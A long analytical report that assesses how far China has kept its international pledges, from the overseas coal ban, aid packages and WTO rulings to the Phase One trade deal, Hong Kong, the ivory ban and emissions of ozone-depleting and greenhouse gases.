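Chinese coal projects abroad were already in decline before Xi's pledge. In June 2021, CREA found that backers had suspended or cancelled more Chinese-backed capacity over the previous five years than they had commissioned, according to Caixin Global's *China-backed overseas coal projects scuttled at growing rate* (2021). Coal was becoming less competitive and local opposition was growing. The capacity shelved or cancelled since 2017 was 4.5 times what had gone into construction, according to The Business Standard's *More China coal investments overseas cancelled than commissioned since 2017*. Nobody announced a new Chinese-backed coal plant in 2020, according to Zawya's *China is ditching funding for coal power*.

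Chinese financing for all kinds of power plants abroad was falling too. Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *No New Coal* tracks overseas plants financed by Chinese companies' direct investment or by China's two main policy banks, which are state banks that lend to serve government goals. These investors and banks backed about 16 GW a year in 2013–19 but only 4 GW a year in 2020–23. Financing peaked in 2016, five years before the pledge.

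The centre found no new Chinese funding for coal plants abroad in 2022 and 2023, and concluded that banks and investors were keeping Xi's promise. But they funded less than 5 GW of power plants of any kind in those two years. Coal makes up 36% of the Chinese-backed capacity now operating abroad. At that share, they would have funded about 1.8 GW of new coal, or two or three plants. A drop from 1.8 GW to zero is a much smaller change than a reader might infer from the 59.3 GW of cancellations.

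There is some direct evidence that the pledge mattered. The Bank of China and the Postal Savings Bank of China said they would not fund new coal power abroad, and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China promised a timetable for gradual withdrawal, according to Dialogue Earth's *China’s no new coal power overseas pledge, one year on*. Construction companies owned by the central government pulled out of projects where binding commitments had not yet taken effect.

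Coal plants were cancelled for different reasons. At the Orion plant in Bangladesh, Chinese lenders withdrew and the government looked for other lenders, including the State Bank of India. It did not find enough money, and the last unit was dropped by 2025. In Kenya, a tribunal revoked the environmental licence of the Lamu coal plant in 2019, and a court upheld that ruling in October 2025. Nesan and colleagues list both plants as cancelled, but only Orion is evidence that China kept its pledge.

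The pledge therefore probably explains only part of the 59.3 GW. It also made China's retreat from overseas coal harder to reverse, which matters more now that countries want coal again. Several governments in Southeast Asia burned more coal after the Strait of Hormuz closed. Li Shuo said that the region's desire for energy security could bring "another round of coal fever" and test China's resolve, according to ABC News' *China has kept its promise to stop funding overseas coal* (2026).

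Xi also promised in 2021 to support green energy in developing countries, but the results of that promise are weaker. Chinese banks and companies funded only 3 GW of renewable capacity abroad in 2022–23. The policy banks had financed 69% of Chinese-backed coal capacity but only 3–4% of wind and solar. Private and state companies paid for wind and solar through direct investment. When the policy banks stopped lending for coal, they had no large renewable business to move the money into.

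### How companies kept building

Xi did not say what "new" meant, and Beijing never gave one agency the job of deciding. In guidelines issued in March 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission told developers to "proceed cautiously" with plants in the final stages of planning (Hong Kong Free Press, *15 China-backed coal plants cancelled since Xi’s ban on new projects*, 2022). CREA calculated that the guidelines could stop 32 planned plants and lead to a review of 36 others. But 18 projects totalling 19.2 GW already had finance and permits and could still go ahead, according to S&P Global (2022). The guidelines left it to companies to withdraw if they had a good enough reason and the penalties were manageable.

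Industrial parks were another gap in the pledge. Isabella Suarez, then a CREA researcher, said that many parks had been in development for years, so a coal plant added to one would not count as new, even if the tender came after the pledge.

Much of the construction since then has been of captive coal plants, which are off the public grid and power one factory or industrial park. In Indonesia, they mostly power nickel smelters. Chinese companies control more than 75% of Indonesia's nickel refining, and some of the nickel goes into electric car batteries. Captive plants account for 1.5 billion of the 3.6 billion tonnes of lifetime emissions from Chinese-backed plants now operating abroad.

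State banks and state-owned companies stopped new coal projects and loans almost immediately after the pledge, according to Nesan and colleagues, while private Chinese companies built more. Some of these plants are new under any definition. One 330 MW unit at the Delong nickel complex in Indonesia was not on CREA's list in 2024 and was running a year later. Another 2.9 GW of captive projects in Indonesia and Zimbabwe first appeared on the list in 2025, all expected to have private Chinese finance.

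Projects that Nesan and colleagues identify as captive make up 4.4 GW of the 12.1 GW under construction, just over a third, although they describe the total as mostly captive. These are the four projects at Indonesian nickel sites and the Prestige plant in Zimbabwe. Much of the rest is in large power stations such as Suralaya in Indonesia and Payra in Bangladesh. Almost all of the 12.1 GW was already under construction a year earlier, and plants that reach that stage are rarely cancelled. So part of what looks like a failure to keep the pledge is construction on older projects, which the pledge doesn't cover on a natural reading of "new".

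Counts of the newer projects depend on what they include. Global Energy Monitor found Chinese involvement in 7.7 GW of coal power under construction abroad in early 2025, most of it for Indonesia's nickel industry (The Jakarta Post, *China still backs overseas coal plants despite 2021 pledge, research shows*, 2025). An Inside Climate News analysis counted at least 17 Chinese-linked units planned or under construction at nine Indonesian plants (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *At least 17 Chinese-invested coal-fired power units still being planned*, 2025).

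State money may also be involved. Hutton (2025) reported in *Indonesia* an allegation that Sinosure, China's state export-credit insurer, and Bank of Jiangsu had helped finance an Indonesian captive plant. Such financing would breach even a narrow version of the promise. A year earlier, CREA named three new projects that appeared to violate the pledge directly, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Three years after China's coal power ban*.

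China has largely kept Xi's promise if he meant that state banks and state companies would not start new coal plants abroad, with the Sinosure allegation as the main doubt. It has broken the promise if he meant that no Chinese company would build one. Most listeners at the UN would have understood him in the wider sense, and people living next to a smelter's power station have little reason to care whether a state or private company owns it.

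Beijing found it easier to stop lending for coal plants abroad than to limit them at home, because it owns the banks and no Chinese province had to give up a power station. It has less direct control over private nickel companies and has not clearly told them that the ban applies to them.

### Money for climate and for Africa

China's aid pledges are hard to check because it does not publish its aid project by project or report it to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that count aid by common rules. Its white papers give totals for several years at a time. AidData, a research lab at the US university William & Mary, pieces the projects together from news reports, official documents and loan contracts.

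| Pledge | Promised | Reported or traced |
|---|---|---|
| Climate fund for developing countries (2015) | 20 billion yuan, about $3.1 billion | About 1.2 billion yuan for climate cooperation with developing countries, 2011–21 |
| Africa, 2016–18 | $60 billion | Over $28 billion in loans in 2016 alone |
| Africa, 2019–21 | $60 billion | No full public account |
| Africa, 2022–24 | $40 billion | About $5.6 billion in loans in 2022–23 |
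| Africa, 2025–27 | 360 billion yuan, about $50 billion | Period not over |

The climate figure comes from China's 2021 white paper on climate policy. It is 6% of the promised sum, even though it includes spending from the four years before the pledge. But in November 2024, Ding Xuexiang told the UN climate conference that China had "provided and mobilised" more than 177 billion yuan for other developing countries since 2016, almost nine times the size of the fund.

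The smaller figure covers the government's climate cooperation budget, which pays for items such as donated solar equipment and training, while "mobilised" money can include loans and company investment. Ding gave no list of projects. Xi promised a dedicated fund, so the smaller figure is the better test, and by that measure China was far behind six years later. The pledge had no deadline, so officials can still call it unfinished.

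China's Africa packages, announced at a summit every three years, combine several kinds of finance. The 2021 package had four parts of about $10 billion each: trade finance, credit lines for African banks, investment by Chinese companies, and reserve assets that China holds at the International Monetary Fund. A Boston University database records loans to African governments and state companies, which leaves out most of that package. So the gap between the $5.6 billion it records and the $40 billion pledged doesn't show that China broke its promise.

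The same database has some evidence that China kept its earlier pledge, made in 2015. About $35 billion of that pledge was for concessional loans and export credit, and lenders signed loans worth most of that amount in one year, though much of it went to Angola. In 2018 Xi said that the whole $60 billion had been "either delivered or arranged". An arranged loan may never be drawn, so his statement doesn't mean that all the money was paid out.

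Official aid totals don't settle the matter either. A 2021 white paper put China's foreign aid at 270 billion yuan for 2013–18 and Africa's share at about 45%, or roughly $3 billion a year. The 2018 package included $15 billion in grants, interest-free loans and concessional loans over three years, or $5 billion a year. Aid to Africa would have had to rise by about two-thirds to meet that pledge, but the white paper's figures stop in 2018, so they can't show whether it did.

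Repackaging makes the totals even harder to interpret. Suppose a Chinese company builds a $200 million solar farm in Zambia with a loan from a Chinese bank. Officials could count it towards both the Africa package and China's climate finance. If the company had planned the farm before the summit, the project would still help to show that China had kept its pledge, even though the pledge added nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether China delivered the full sums in its packages since 2018.

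### Vaccines, biodiversity and health

In August 2021 Xi said China would strive to provide 2 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine to the world that year. By the end of December officials reported that it had supplied more than 2 billion to over 120 countries and international organisations. China kept this promise as worded, since "provide" covered both exports and gifts, but most of the doses were sold, mainly by the manufacturers Sinopharm and Sinovac. The total is therefore better evidence of China's manufacturing output than of its generosity.

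The promise to Africa was more specific and less well kept. In November 2021 Xi pledged another 1 billion doses for the continent, 600 million as donations and 400 million through joint production and other arrangements. African countries had received roughly a billion doses from all suppliers combined by the end of 2022, so China can't have come close. The shortfall is poor evidence that China was unwilling to deliver, because demand had collapsed by then and many governments had more vaccine than they could use.

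In October 2021, at a UN biodiversity conference hosted by China, Xi promised 1.5 billion yuan, about $230 million, to start a Kunming Biodiversity Fund for developing countries. The fund formally opened in May 2024, more than two and a half years later. That is slow for a sum this small, but the government did create the institution it had promised. How well China keeps the pledge will depend mainly on the fund's grants.

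A health funding pledge can be impossible to check if its purpose is loosely defined. In May 2020 Xi told the World Health Organization's annual assembly that China would provide $2 billion over two years for the pandemic response and for "economic and social development" in affected countries. The money was not for the organisation itself, as some listeners thought, and almost any aid project in a poor country would fit the stated purpose.

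In May 2025, after the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), China pledged the organisation $500 million over five years. The WHO publishes what each member pays, so outsiders will be able to track the money, but they will need to separate it from China's compulsory dues, which are among the largest of any member.

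## Trade deals, the WTO and Hong Kong

Other governments can do little if China is slow to set up an aid fund, but if they think it has broken a trade promise, they can bring a legal case or put tariffs on Chinese goods. That threat should make trade promises harder to break, and it has worked fairly well at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and judges the rules of international trade.

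### What China promised on joining the WTO

China joined the WTO in December 2001. It promised to lower tariffs, to open services such as banking and telecoms to foreign companies, and to bring its laws into line with WTO rules. It also accepted terms that most members never faced. It agreed to give up almost all export taxes and let markets set prices. It said that state-owned companies would buy and sell on purely commercial grounds, and that officials would not make foreign investors hand over technology in return for approval.

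China carried out the WTO commitments that could be written into a tariff schedule or a statute. Its average tariff fell from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% by 2010. According to a 2018 white paper, the central government revised or scrapped more than 2,300 laws and regulations, and local governments did the same to about 190,000. Some of this would have happened anyway, since then-premier Zhu Rongji wanted WTO membership partly to push through reforms that state companies were resisting.

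The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates for the United States, reports to Congress every year on the WTO commitments it thinks China has not met. The latest edition, the *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), still lists industrial plans, state-owned enterprises, technology transfer and subsidies among its concerns. In an earlier report, USTR called China's record "poor" and its economic system "predatory", according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Predatory Chinese Trade Practices May Require Extra WTO Responses, USTR Says*.

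The complaint about subsidies is the easiest to check. WTO members must regularly report the subsidies they pay, but China did not report any from its provincial and local governments until 2016. China says it made a full report in 2019. The trade lawyer Weihuan Zhou points out in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* that in 2021 the WTO's own staff still found the information on industrial subsidies strikingly inadequate.

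Forced technology transfer is much harder to prove. Suppose an official tells a foreign carmaker that its permit application would go faster if it shared a battery design with its Chinese partner. Nobody writes this down, and the carmaker won't complain publicly because it still wants the permit. China denied that it did such things, then banned officials from doing them in a law that took effect in 2020. Outsiders can confirm that the ban exists but have no good way to check whether officials obey it.

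China rejects the American account. According to Inside U.S. Trade's *Chinese business rep*, the China Chamber of International Commerce, a business body, said that China had kept its commitments and that USTR should not count dispute cases as evidence against it. Since 2023 China's Commerce Ministry has published a yearly report on American breaches. MOFCOM (2025) said these include trade bullying and double standards on industrial policy.

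Much of the quarrel is about whether China promised to become a market economy. American officials have often argued as if it did. Zhou thinks the broad clauses on prices and state companies come close, but do not commit China to change its economic model. He notes that by 2021 no government had brought a case under them. China, in turn, objects that after 2016 the United States and the European Union kept using a special, harsher method for calculating duties on cheap Chinese goods. China had accepted this method when it joined the WTO, but understood that the right to use it would end after fifteen years. Zhou examined the limited record of the negotiations and concluded that China had the stronger argument.

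### How China responds when it loses a case

China has a good record of complying with WTO rulings. *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (Bacchus, Lester and Zhu, 2018) reviewed the 41 complaints that governments had filed against China since 2004, which concerned 27 separate matters. China moved towards opening its market in 21 of the 22 matters that had finished, and Mexico had dropped its complaint in the other. The paper found no case in which China simply ignored a ruling. The United States did so over cotton subsidies, and the EU still refused hormone-treated beef after losing. It is harder to judge whether China keeps its WTO obligations in general, as Simon Lester of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019).

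James Bacchus once sat on the WTO's appeals body, and his co-authors were arguing against Trump's tariffs, so all three had reasons to want the system to look effective. But Zhou reached a similar result three years later. In 27 finished cases, of which China had settled 15 and lost 12, he found only one major failure to comply, over the right to import films.

Obeying a ruling can still change very little. Timothy Webster, an American law professor, called this "paper compliance" in an article that the blog International Law Reporter (2013) summarised. He thought China's record was strong but argued that changing a law does not guarantee compliance. The best example is card payments. In 2012 the WTO ruled that China had discriminated against foreign companies that process card transactions, to the benefit of its own network, UnionPay. China then took these steps:

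- It repealed several of the offending documents in 2013.
- It issued licensing rules in 2016.
- It began accepting foreign applications in June 2017.
- By late 2018 it had approved none of them.

American Express's joint venture got a licence in June 2020, almost eight years after the ruling, and Mastercard's got one in 2023. By then Chinese companies had long dominated the market. Each step brought China closer to complying with the text of the ruling, and no single delay was an obvious violation.

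The WTO's remedies reward this kind of delay, because a country that loses must change its policy but need not compensate exporters for past losses. In 2010 China put extra duties on American chicken, which it said was subsidised and unfairly cheap. It lost a WTO case over them in 2013, then reopened its own investigation, adjusted the rates and kept the duties. The United States had to win a second case before China dropped them in February 2018. In a dispute over car parts, China's protective measures lasted about three and a half years, and by the end its car industry was the second largest in the world.

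A ruling also covers only the measures challenged in that case. China removed its illegal export limits on one group of raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in 2015. In 2016 the United States and the EU complained about similar limits on other materials, including cobalt and graphite, and China quickly removed those too. Sometimes there is no written measure to challenge. In 2020 officials reportedly told state-owned importers to stop buying Australian coal without issuing a written order.

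Zhou stresses that other members use the same loopholes, and that the United States kept calculating some duties in a way the WTO had repeatedly ruled against. A Cato Institute event on his 2019 book summed up his view that China's compliance was imperfect but as good as other trading nations'. He also found that complying often suited Beijing. For example, dropping subsidies for wind turbine makers fitted its industrial plans and did those companies little harm.

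If a government ignores a WTO ruling, the winner may get permission to raise its own tariffs by an amount that matches the damage. This threat has weakened since December 2019, when the appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments. The losing government can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force. China joined the EU and others in a substitute system for appeals, but Zhou warned that China would have less reason to comply if the main system stayed broken.

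### The $200 billion purchase promise

In January 2020 China signed the "Phase One" deal to pause a trade war with the United States. It promised that its purchases of American goods and services in 2020 and 2021 would exceed 2017 levels by a combined total of at least $200 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Section 301 and China* (2026), the promised increase consisted of $77.7 billion in manufactured goods, $52.4 billion in energy, $37.9 billion in services and $32 billion in farm products.

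The table shows American exports to China of the products the deal covered, in billions of dollars, rounded. The figures come from *An Update on the U.S.–China Phase One Trade Deal* (2021), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 target | 2021 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 67 | 60 | 56 | 99 | 111 |
| Farm products | 21 | 15 | 27 | 33 | 40 |
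| Energy | 8 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| Services | 55 | 57 | 40 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 133 | 227 | 273 |

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases throughout. His final count was that China had met 57% of its commitment, Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. December trade data reveals massive shortfall in China's 'Phase 1'* reported. That percentage applies to everything China was supposed to buy, about $500 billion, and not just to the extra $200 billion. China bought about $285 billion, less than the $300 billion it would have bought over two years at the 2017 rate, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. If U.S. exports to China had stayed at their 2019 level, China would have met 54% of its commitment.

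The pandemic explains part of the gap. Chinese tourists and students stayed at home, and American services exports to China fell to about $40 billion in 2020 and an annual rate of $36 billion in early 2021. If these exports had remained at their 2019 level, China would have bought about $38 billion more over the two years, which is less than a fifth of the $215 billion shortfall. Aircraft sales reached only 18% of the target, according to GTR's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact*. Airlines had little use for new planes in those years, and Boeing's 737 MAX had been grounded since 2019.

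Most of the rest had other causes. China's total imports barely fell in 2020 and rose by about 30% in 2021, so its economy could certainly have bought more. According to the Congressional Research Service, China was trying to diversify its suppliers of food and energy, and may have held back some American exports by reclaiming shipping containers from US ports before exporters could fill them. Both countries also kept most of their tariffs. Bown's study of the first year likewise found that the pandemic was only partly to blame, as reported in *The centerpiece of Trump's trade deal with China 'failed spectacularly'* (Elegant, 2021).

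The targets were also unrealistic. The 2021 target was about double what China had bought in 2019. Bown told The Diplomat (2022) that the $200 billion was "too aspirational" and may have been chosen as a big number for an election campaign. Farm products came closest, reaching 83% of their target, according to Mullen's *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*. State-owned companies do much of China's grain buying, so Beijing could order purchases directly, and Chinese farmers needed feed as they rebuilt their pig herds after swine fever.

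China broke the purchase promise as worded. But Beijing chooses its own climate targets and usually leaves itself a margin, whereas it accepted the $200 billion purchase target under threat of more tariffs. Chinese officials evidently will sign a number they are unlikely to reach if that avoids something worse, and their usual caution doesn't extend to targets set by others.

China did more to carry out the rest of the deal. It licensed several American financial companies and changed its rules on trade secrets, patents and foreign ownership. Hunter Clark of the New York Federal Reserve thought the chapters on these subjects deserved more attention than the purchases. Some of China's promises in them were small, however. It agreed to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express but not to approve them, though it had lost the WTO case on that subject eight years earlier.

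The deal let either side retaliate if talks failed to settle a complaint within 90 days. Washington did not use this clause when the purchases fell short. USTR (2025) did not open an investigation into whether China had carried out the agreement until October 2025, almost four years after the purchasing period ended. China's Commerce Ministry replied in February 2026 that the accusation was unfounded and told Washington to "not shift blame" (Wang, 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). China had argued in an April 2025 white paper that it kept its side and that the United States broke the deal with export controls and sanctions on Chinese companies.

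### Soybeans and rare earths in 2025 and 2026

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods steeply in 2025. China responded with tariffs, stopped ordering American soybeans for several months and began requiring licences for exports of rare earths, on which American carmakers and arms manufacturers depend. Ten years earlier, the WTO had made China abandon its export quotas on rare earths. The licences had a different legal basis, national security, but gave Beijing similar power over foreign buyers.

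Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce on 30 October 2025. The White House said China would buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed an agreement on farm trade but did not publish the tonnages. China also suspended its newest export controls for a year, and the United States halved a tariff tied to fentanyl.

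In January 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had bought the first 12 million tonnes of soybeans, a few weeks after the date the White House gave. State-owned companies placed most of the orders, even though Brazilian soybeans were cheaper. The first full-year target runs to the end of December 2026.

These numbers are much smaller than those of 2020. The United States shipped about 27 million tonnes of soybeans to China in 2024, so the new promise of 25 million a year would not restore trade to its level before the dispute. Total American exports to China have not recovered from the tariffs either. They came to $106.3 billion in 2025, according to The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026). That is 18% less than the $130 billion of goods that China bought in 2017, the baseline year for Phase One.

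The threat of retaliation sustained this truce better than it had enforced Phase One. Each side could withdraw something the other needed within weeks, and soybean shipments are easy to verify. The purchases promised in 2020 were spread over two years and depended on thousands of private buyers, and Washington never made clear how it would respond to a shortfall. But the threat of retaliation also helps a government break its promises, because China can use its control of rare earth supplies to deter complaints as well as to respond to tariffs.

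### Hong Kong

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in December 1984 and registered it with the United Nations as a treaty. Britain agreed to return the territory in 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would have a "high degree of autonomy, except in foreign and defence affairs", its own laws and independent courts, and freedom of speech, the press and assembly. These policies were to stay unchanged for 50 years, until 2047. An annex made the Hong Kong government responsible for keeping public order.

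For two decades China left much of this in place, though disputes over elections grew. In 2019 there were huge and sometimes violent protests, at first against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. On 30 June 2020 the standing committee of China's legislature passed a national security law for Hong Kong, bypassing the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. The city's leader picks which judges may hear these cases, and Beijing can move some cases to mainland courts. A mainland security office operates in the city outside local jurisdiction.

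The government then used the law against its political opponents. In November 2024 a court jailed 45 of them for four to ten years over an unofficial primary election. In December 2025 another court convicted Jimmy Lai, the founder of a pro-democracy newspaper that had closed in 2021, of colluding with foreign forces.

Britain called the law a clear and serious breach of the treaty. After Beijing rewrote the city's election rules in March 2021, Britain said China was in a "state of ongoing non-compliance". China answers that Hong Kong is an internal matter and that Britain has had no right to supervise it since 1997. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said in 2017 that the declaration was a historical document that no longer had practical significance. China also argues that the promises were its own statement of policy, not obligations to Britain, and that national security is always a matter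 for the central government. Hong Kong's constitution required the city to pass its own security law, and after 23 years it had not done so.

The wording of the treaty supports Britain on the main legal point. The Chinese government "declares" its policies in the third paragraph, but in the seventh both governments agree to implement those declarations. China's argument about security is stronger, since the treaty barely covers the subject and any state would claim some role in it. But it is hard to reconcile mainland officers beyond the reach of local courts with the annex on public order, or the jailing of people for organising a primary with the promised freedoms. China kept the separate currency, customs territory and commercial courts, which are useful to it, but broke the political part of the treaty with 27 years left to run.

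No tribunal will settle the question, because the treaty has no dispute clause and China does not accept the general authority of the International Court of Justice. Britain offered many Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship and the United States imposed sanctions on officials, but neither changed Beijing's policy. At the UN Human Rights Council in July 2020, 53 countries backed the security law and 27 criticised it, so China's reputation outside the West suffered little.

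Hong Kong is a single, extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how China treats most pledges. China's leaders hold that no agreement can limit their control of Chinese territory, and in 2019 they believed they were losing that control. Nothing similar was at stake in a dispute over chicken duties or a promise to install solar panels. The case is more relevant to promises that would restrict the Communist Party's hold on power or let foreigners inspect its security services. The Hong Kong promise was part of a formal treaty, but that gave it little protection once China's leaders saw it as a threat.

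## Bans on ivory, ozone-destroying gases and fentanyl

Keeping the Hong Kong promise would have limited the Communist Party's own power. China has also promised to stop its companies and traders from selling or releasing certain substances, including elephant ivory, two industrial gases and the opioid fentanyl. Like Xi's promise to limit coal power at home, these promises require restraint, but keeping them threatened far fewer jobs and profits.

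### Ivory

Until 2017 China had a legal ivory trade alongside a much larger illegal one. In 2008 it bought 62 tonnes of tusks at an internationally approved sale, and the government released them gradually to licensed carvers. The legal shops helped smugglers, because a customer could not tell whether a carving came from an approved tusk or a recently poached elephant.

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised "nearly complete bans" on importing and exporting ivory, and "significant and timely steps" to halt domestic trade, but set no date. On 30 December 2016 the State Council announced a ban on commercial carving and sales, according to TRAFFIC, a group that monitors the wildlife trade. Officials said it would close 34 workshops and 143 shops. They shut 67 of these businesses by the end of March 2017 and the rest by 31 December, when the ban took full effect. The forestry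 administration ran the closures, and the culture ministry was to help carvers find other work. Auction houses can still sell authenticated antiques. China kept the promise as worded, 27 months after making it.

The conservation charity WWF has surveyed 2,000 people in 15 Chinese cities each year. Before the ban, 43% said they intended to buy ivory. In 2020, 19% did, and the figure dropped to 8% after interviewers reminded people of the ban. Demand fell again in 2021, according to WWF's *Consumer Demand for Elephant Ivory Remains in Decline*.

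These surveys probably exaggerate the decline, since people may not admit to wanting to buy something illegal. Some buyers also turned to buying ivory abroad. WWF's *Demand Under the Ban* reported that the share of travellers who said they had bought ivory on a trip rose from 18% in 2018 to 27% in 2019. Smuggling continued along the border with Vietnam, and in 2018 only 8% of people mentioned the ban without prompting, according to 3BL Media's *New Studies Show Progress Against Ivory Trade, Thanks to China Ban*. The 2020 survey took place when the pandemic had stopped most foreign travel, which would have cut purchases abroad regardless of the law.

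The ban probably sped up a fall in ivory prices that had already begun. Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin, who studied Chinese markets for the charity Save the Elephants, found that a kilogram of raw ivory cost about $2,100 in early 2014 and $730 in early 2017. They thought slower economic growth and Xi's campaign against corruption had contributed, because businesspeople often gave carvings to officials. Traders also expected a ban after the 2015 promise.

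The government gave up very little by imposing the ban. Fewer than 200 businesses had to close, and no province depended on them. The ban also made the inspectors' job easier. They used to have to check whether a shop's certificates matched its carvings, but now almost any ivory on sale is illegal.

### How scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China

CFC-11, a gas used in making insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. China closed its last licensed factories in 2007, with money from a fund that richer treaty members pay into.

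In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that CFC-11 was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, plus or minus 5,000. Measurements from the team's remote stations suggested that the gas came from East Asia but were not enough to locate the source more precisely.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues then used two stations downwind of China. One is at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and the other is on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They worked out the source in three steps:

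- Instruments at the stations measured CFC-11 many times a day. Clean ocean air gave a steady background level, and the readings jumped when the wind carried pollution from a source.
- Computer models used weather records to work out where the air in each jump had been over the previous days.
- The researchers estimated how much each area must have emitted to produce the readings. Four separate modelling systems gave similar answers.

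Researchers concluded, as they explained in Dialogue Earth, that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, and that most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. The estimate was uncertain by 3,000 tonnes either way, but emissions fairly clearly rose. This rise made up at least 40–60% of the global increase. The monitoring stations receive too little air from western China to measure emissions there, and nobody has located the source of the rest of the global increase.

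Emissions of two related chemicals suggest that factories were making new CFC-11, although the gas could in principle have come from demolished buildings, since old foam leaks it for decades. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process usually also yields CFC-12, another banned gas. Emissions of both chemicals were higher than expected, and they later fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. We would expect this delay if factories had made new CFC-11 and then stopped, because foam would keep leaking the gas for a while.

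The study could not identify the companies or industries responsible. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times had already found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Companies told the campaigners that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

### China's response and the fall in emissions

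China's environment ministry at first played down the problem. In 2018 it inspected more than 1,000 companies and found CFC-11 at about ten of them. Officials said the illegal production they uncovered was far too small to explain the measurements.

The ministry then installed monitoring equipment at factories that produce carbon tetrachloride and set up new testing laboratories, and the authorities closed some illegal plants. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of a foam company for ten months in China's first criminal conviction of this kind.

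By 2019 eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below the 7,200 tonnes of 2008–12 and about 10,000 tonnes (give or take 3,000) less than in 2014–17. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) introduced the studies that measured the decline. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the worldwide fall, according to Science News. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that more recent air measurements also show a lasting decline in China's emissions of CFC-12.

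Publicity probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the measurements suggest that illegal production was already falling in 2017–18 and the first study appeared only in May 2018. Beijing had been sending environmental inspectors to the provinces since 2016, and they may have closed some of the factories while looking for other kinds of pollution.

China failed to keep its treaty commitment on CFC-11 for several years and then largely restored compliance. The ban was absolute, so officials could not argue that some CFC-11 was acceptable. The offenders seem to have been mostly small companies with little political influence. Foam and other products in eastern China may contain up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas than before 2013, and it will do further damage as it slowly leaks out.

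### Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23

HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that traps about 14,600 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Most of it forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. China produced 79% of the HFC-23 that countries reported generating in 2023.

Factories can destroy the gas by burning it. Until the early 2010s, a UN scheme paid Chinese plants to do this, and outside auditors verified the results. From 1995 to 2014, worldwide emissions measured in the atmosphere closely matched the reported figures. A gap opened in 2015, when China and a few other countries reported destroying much more of the gas but measured emissions kept rising.

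In April 2021 Xi promised that China would accept the Kigali Amendment, which requires members to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". China joined within months, and the rules took effect there that September. The table compares the HFC-23 emissions that scientists measured from eastern China with those the government reported for the whole country, in tonnes. The measurements come from Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, and the reported figures from the Montreal Protocol Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

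| Year | Measured, eastern China | Reported, all of China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,000 ± 700 | 48 |
| 2021 | 4,600 ± 500 | 1,090 |
| 2022 | 4,900 ± 700 | 637 |
| 2023 | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 |
| 2024 | – | 938 |

Emissions peaked at about 8,000 tonnes in 2019, fell before China joined the amendment, and have not clearly fallen since. The gap in 2023 was 4,700 tonnes, which warms the climate about as much as 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is more than twice the 30 million tonnes that China plans to save by 2030 through projects on gases other than carbon dioxide.

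If all the measured HFC-23 came from HCFC-22 production, about 29% of the gas that China's factories generated in 2023 escaped into the air. The official figures imply less than 5%. The pattern of emissions suggests that the gas came from known factories, so the most likely explanations are that their equipment destroyed less of it than they reported or that they miscounted.

Companies can easily miscount their HFC-23 emissions because they calculate them by subtracting the amount destroyed from an estimate of the amount formed. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and estimates that HFC-23 formed at a rate of 1.6%, or 1,600 tonnes. It destroys 1,550 tonnes and reports emissions of 50 tonnes. If the true rate was 1.8%, the factory generated 1,800 tonnes and released 250, five times what it reported.

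Since 2021 China's environment ministry has sent experts to check every HCFC-22 producer each year. But some companies did not take daily samples, because the gas at the sampling point can contain dangerous hydrofluoric acid. The experts could also choose their own method of estimating. The ministry issued a standard method that took effect on 1 March 2026 and trained more than 120 company staff and local officials to use it. No published measurements yet show whether the new rules have narrowed the gap.

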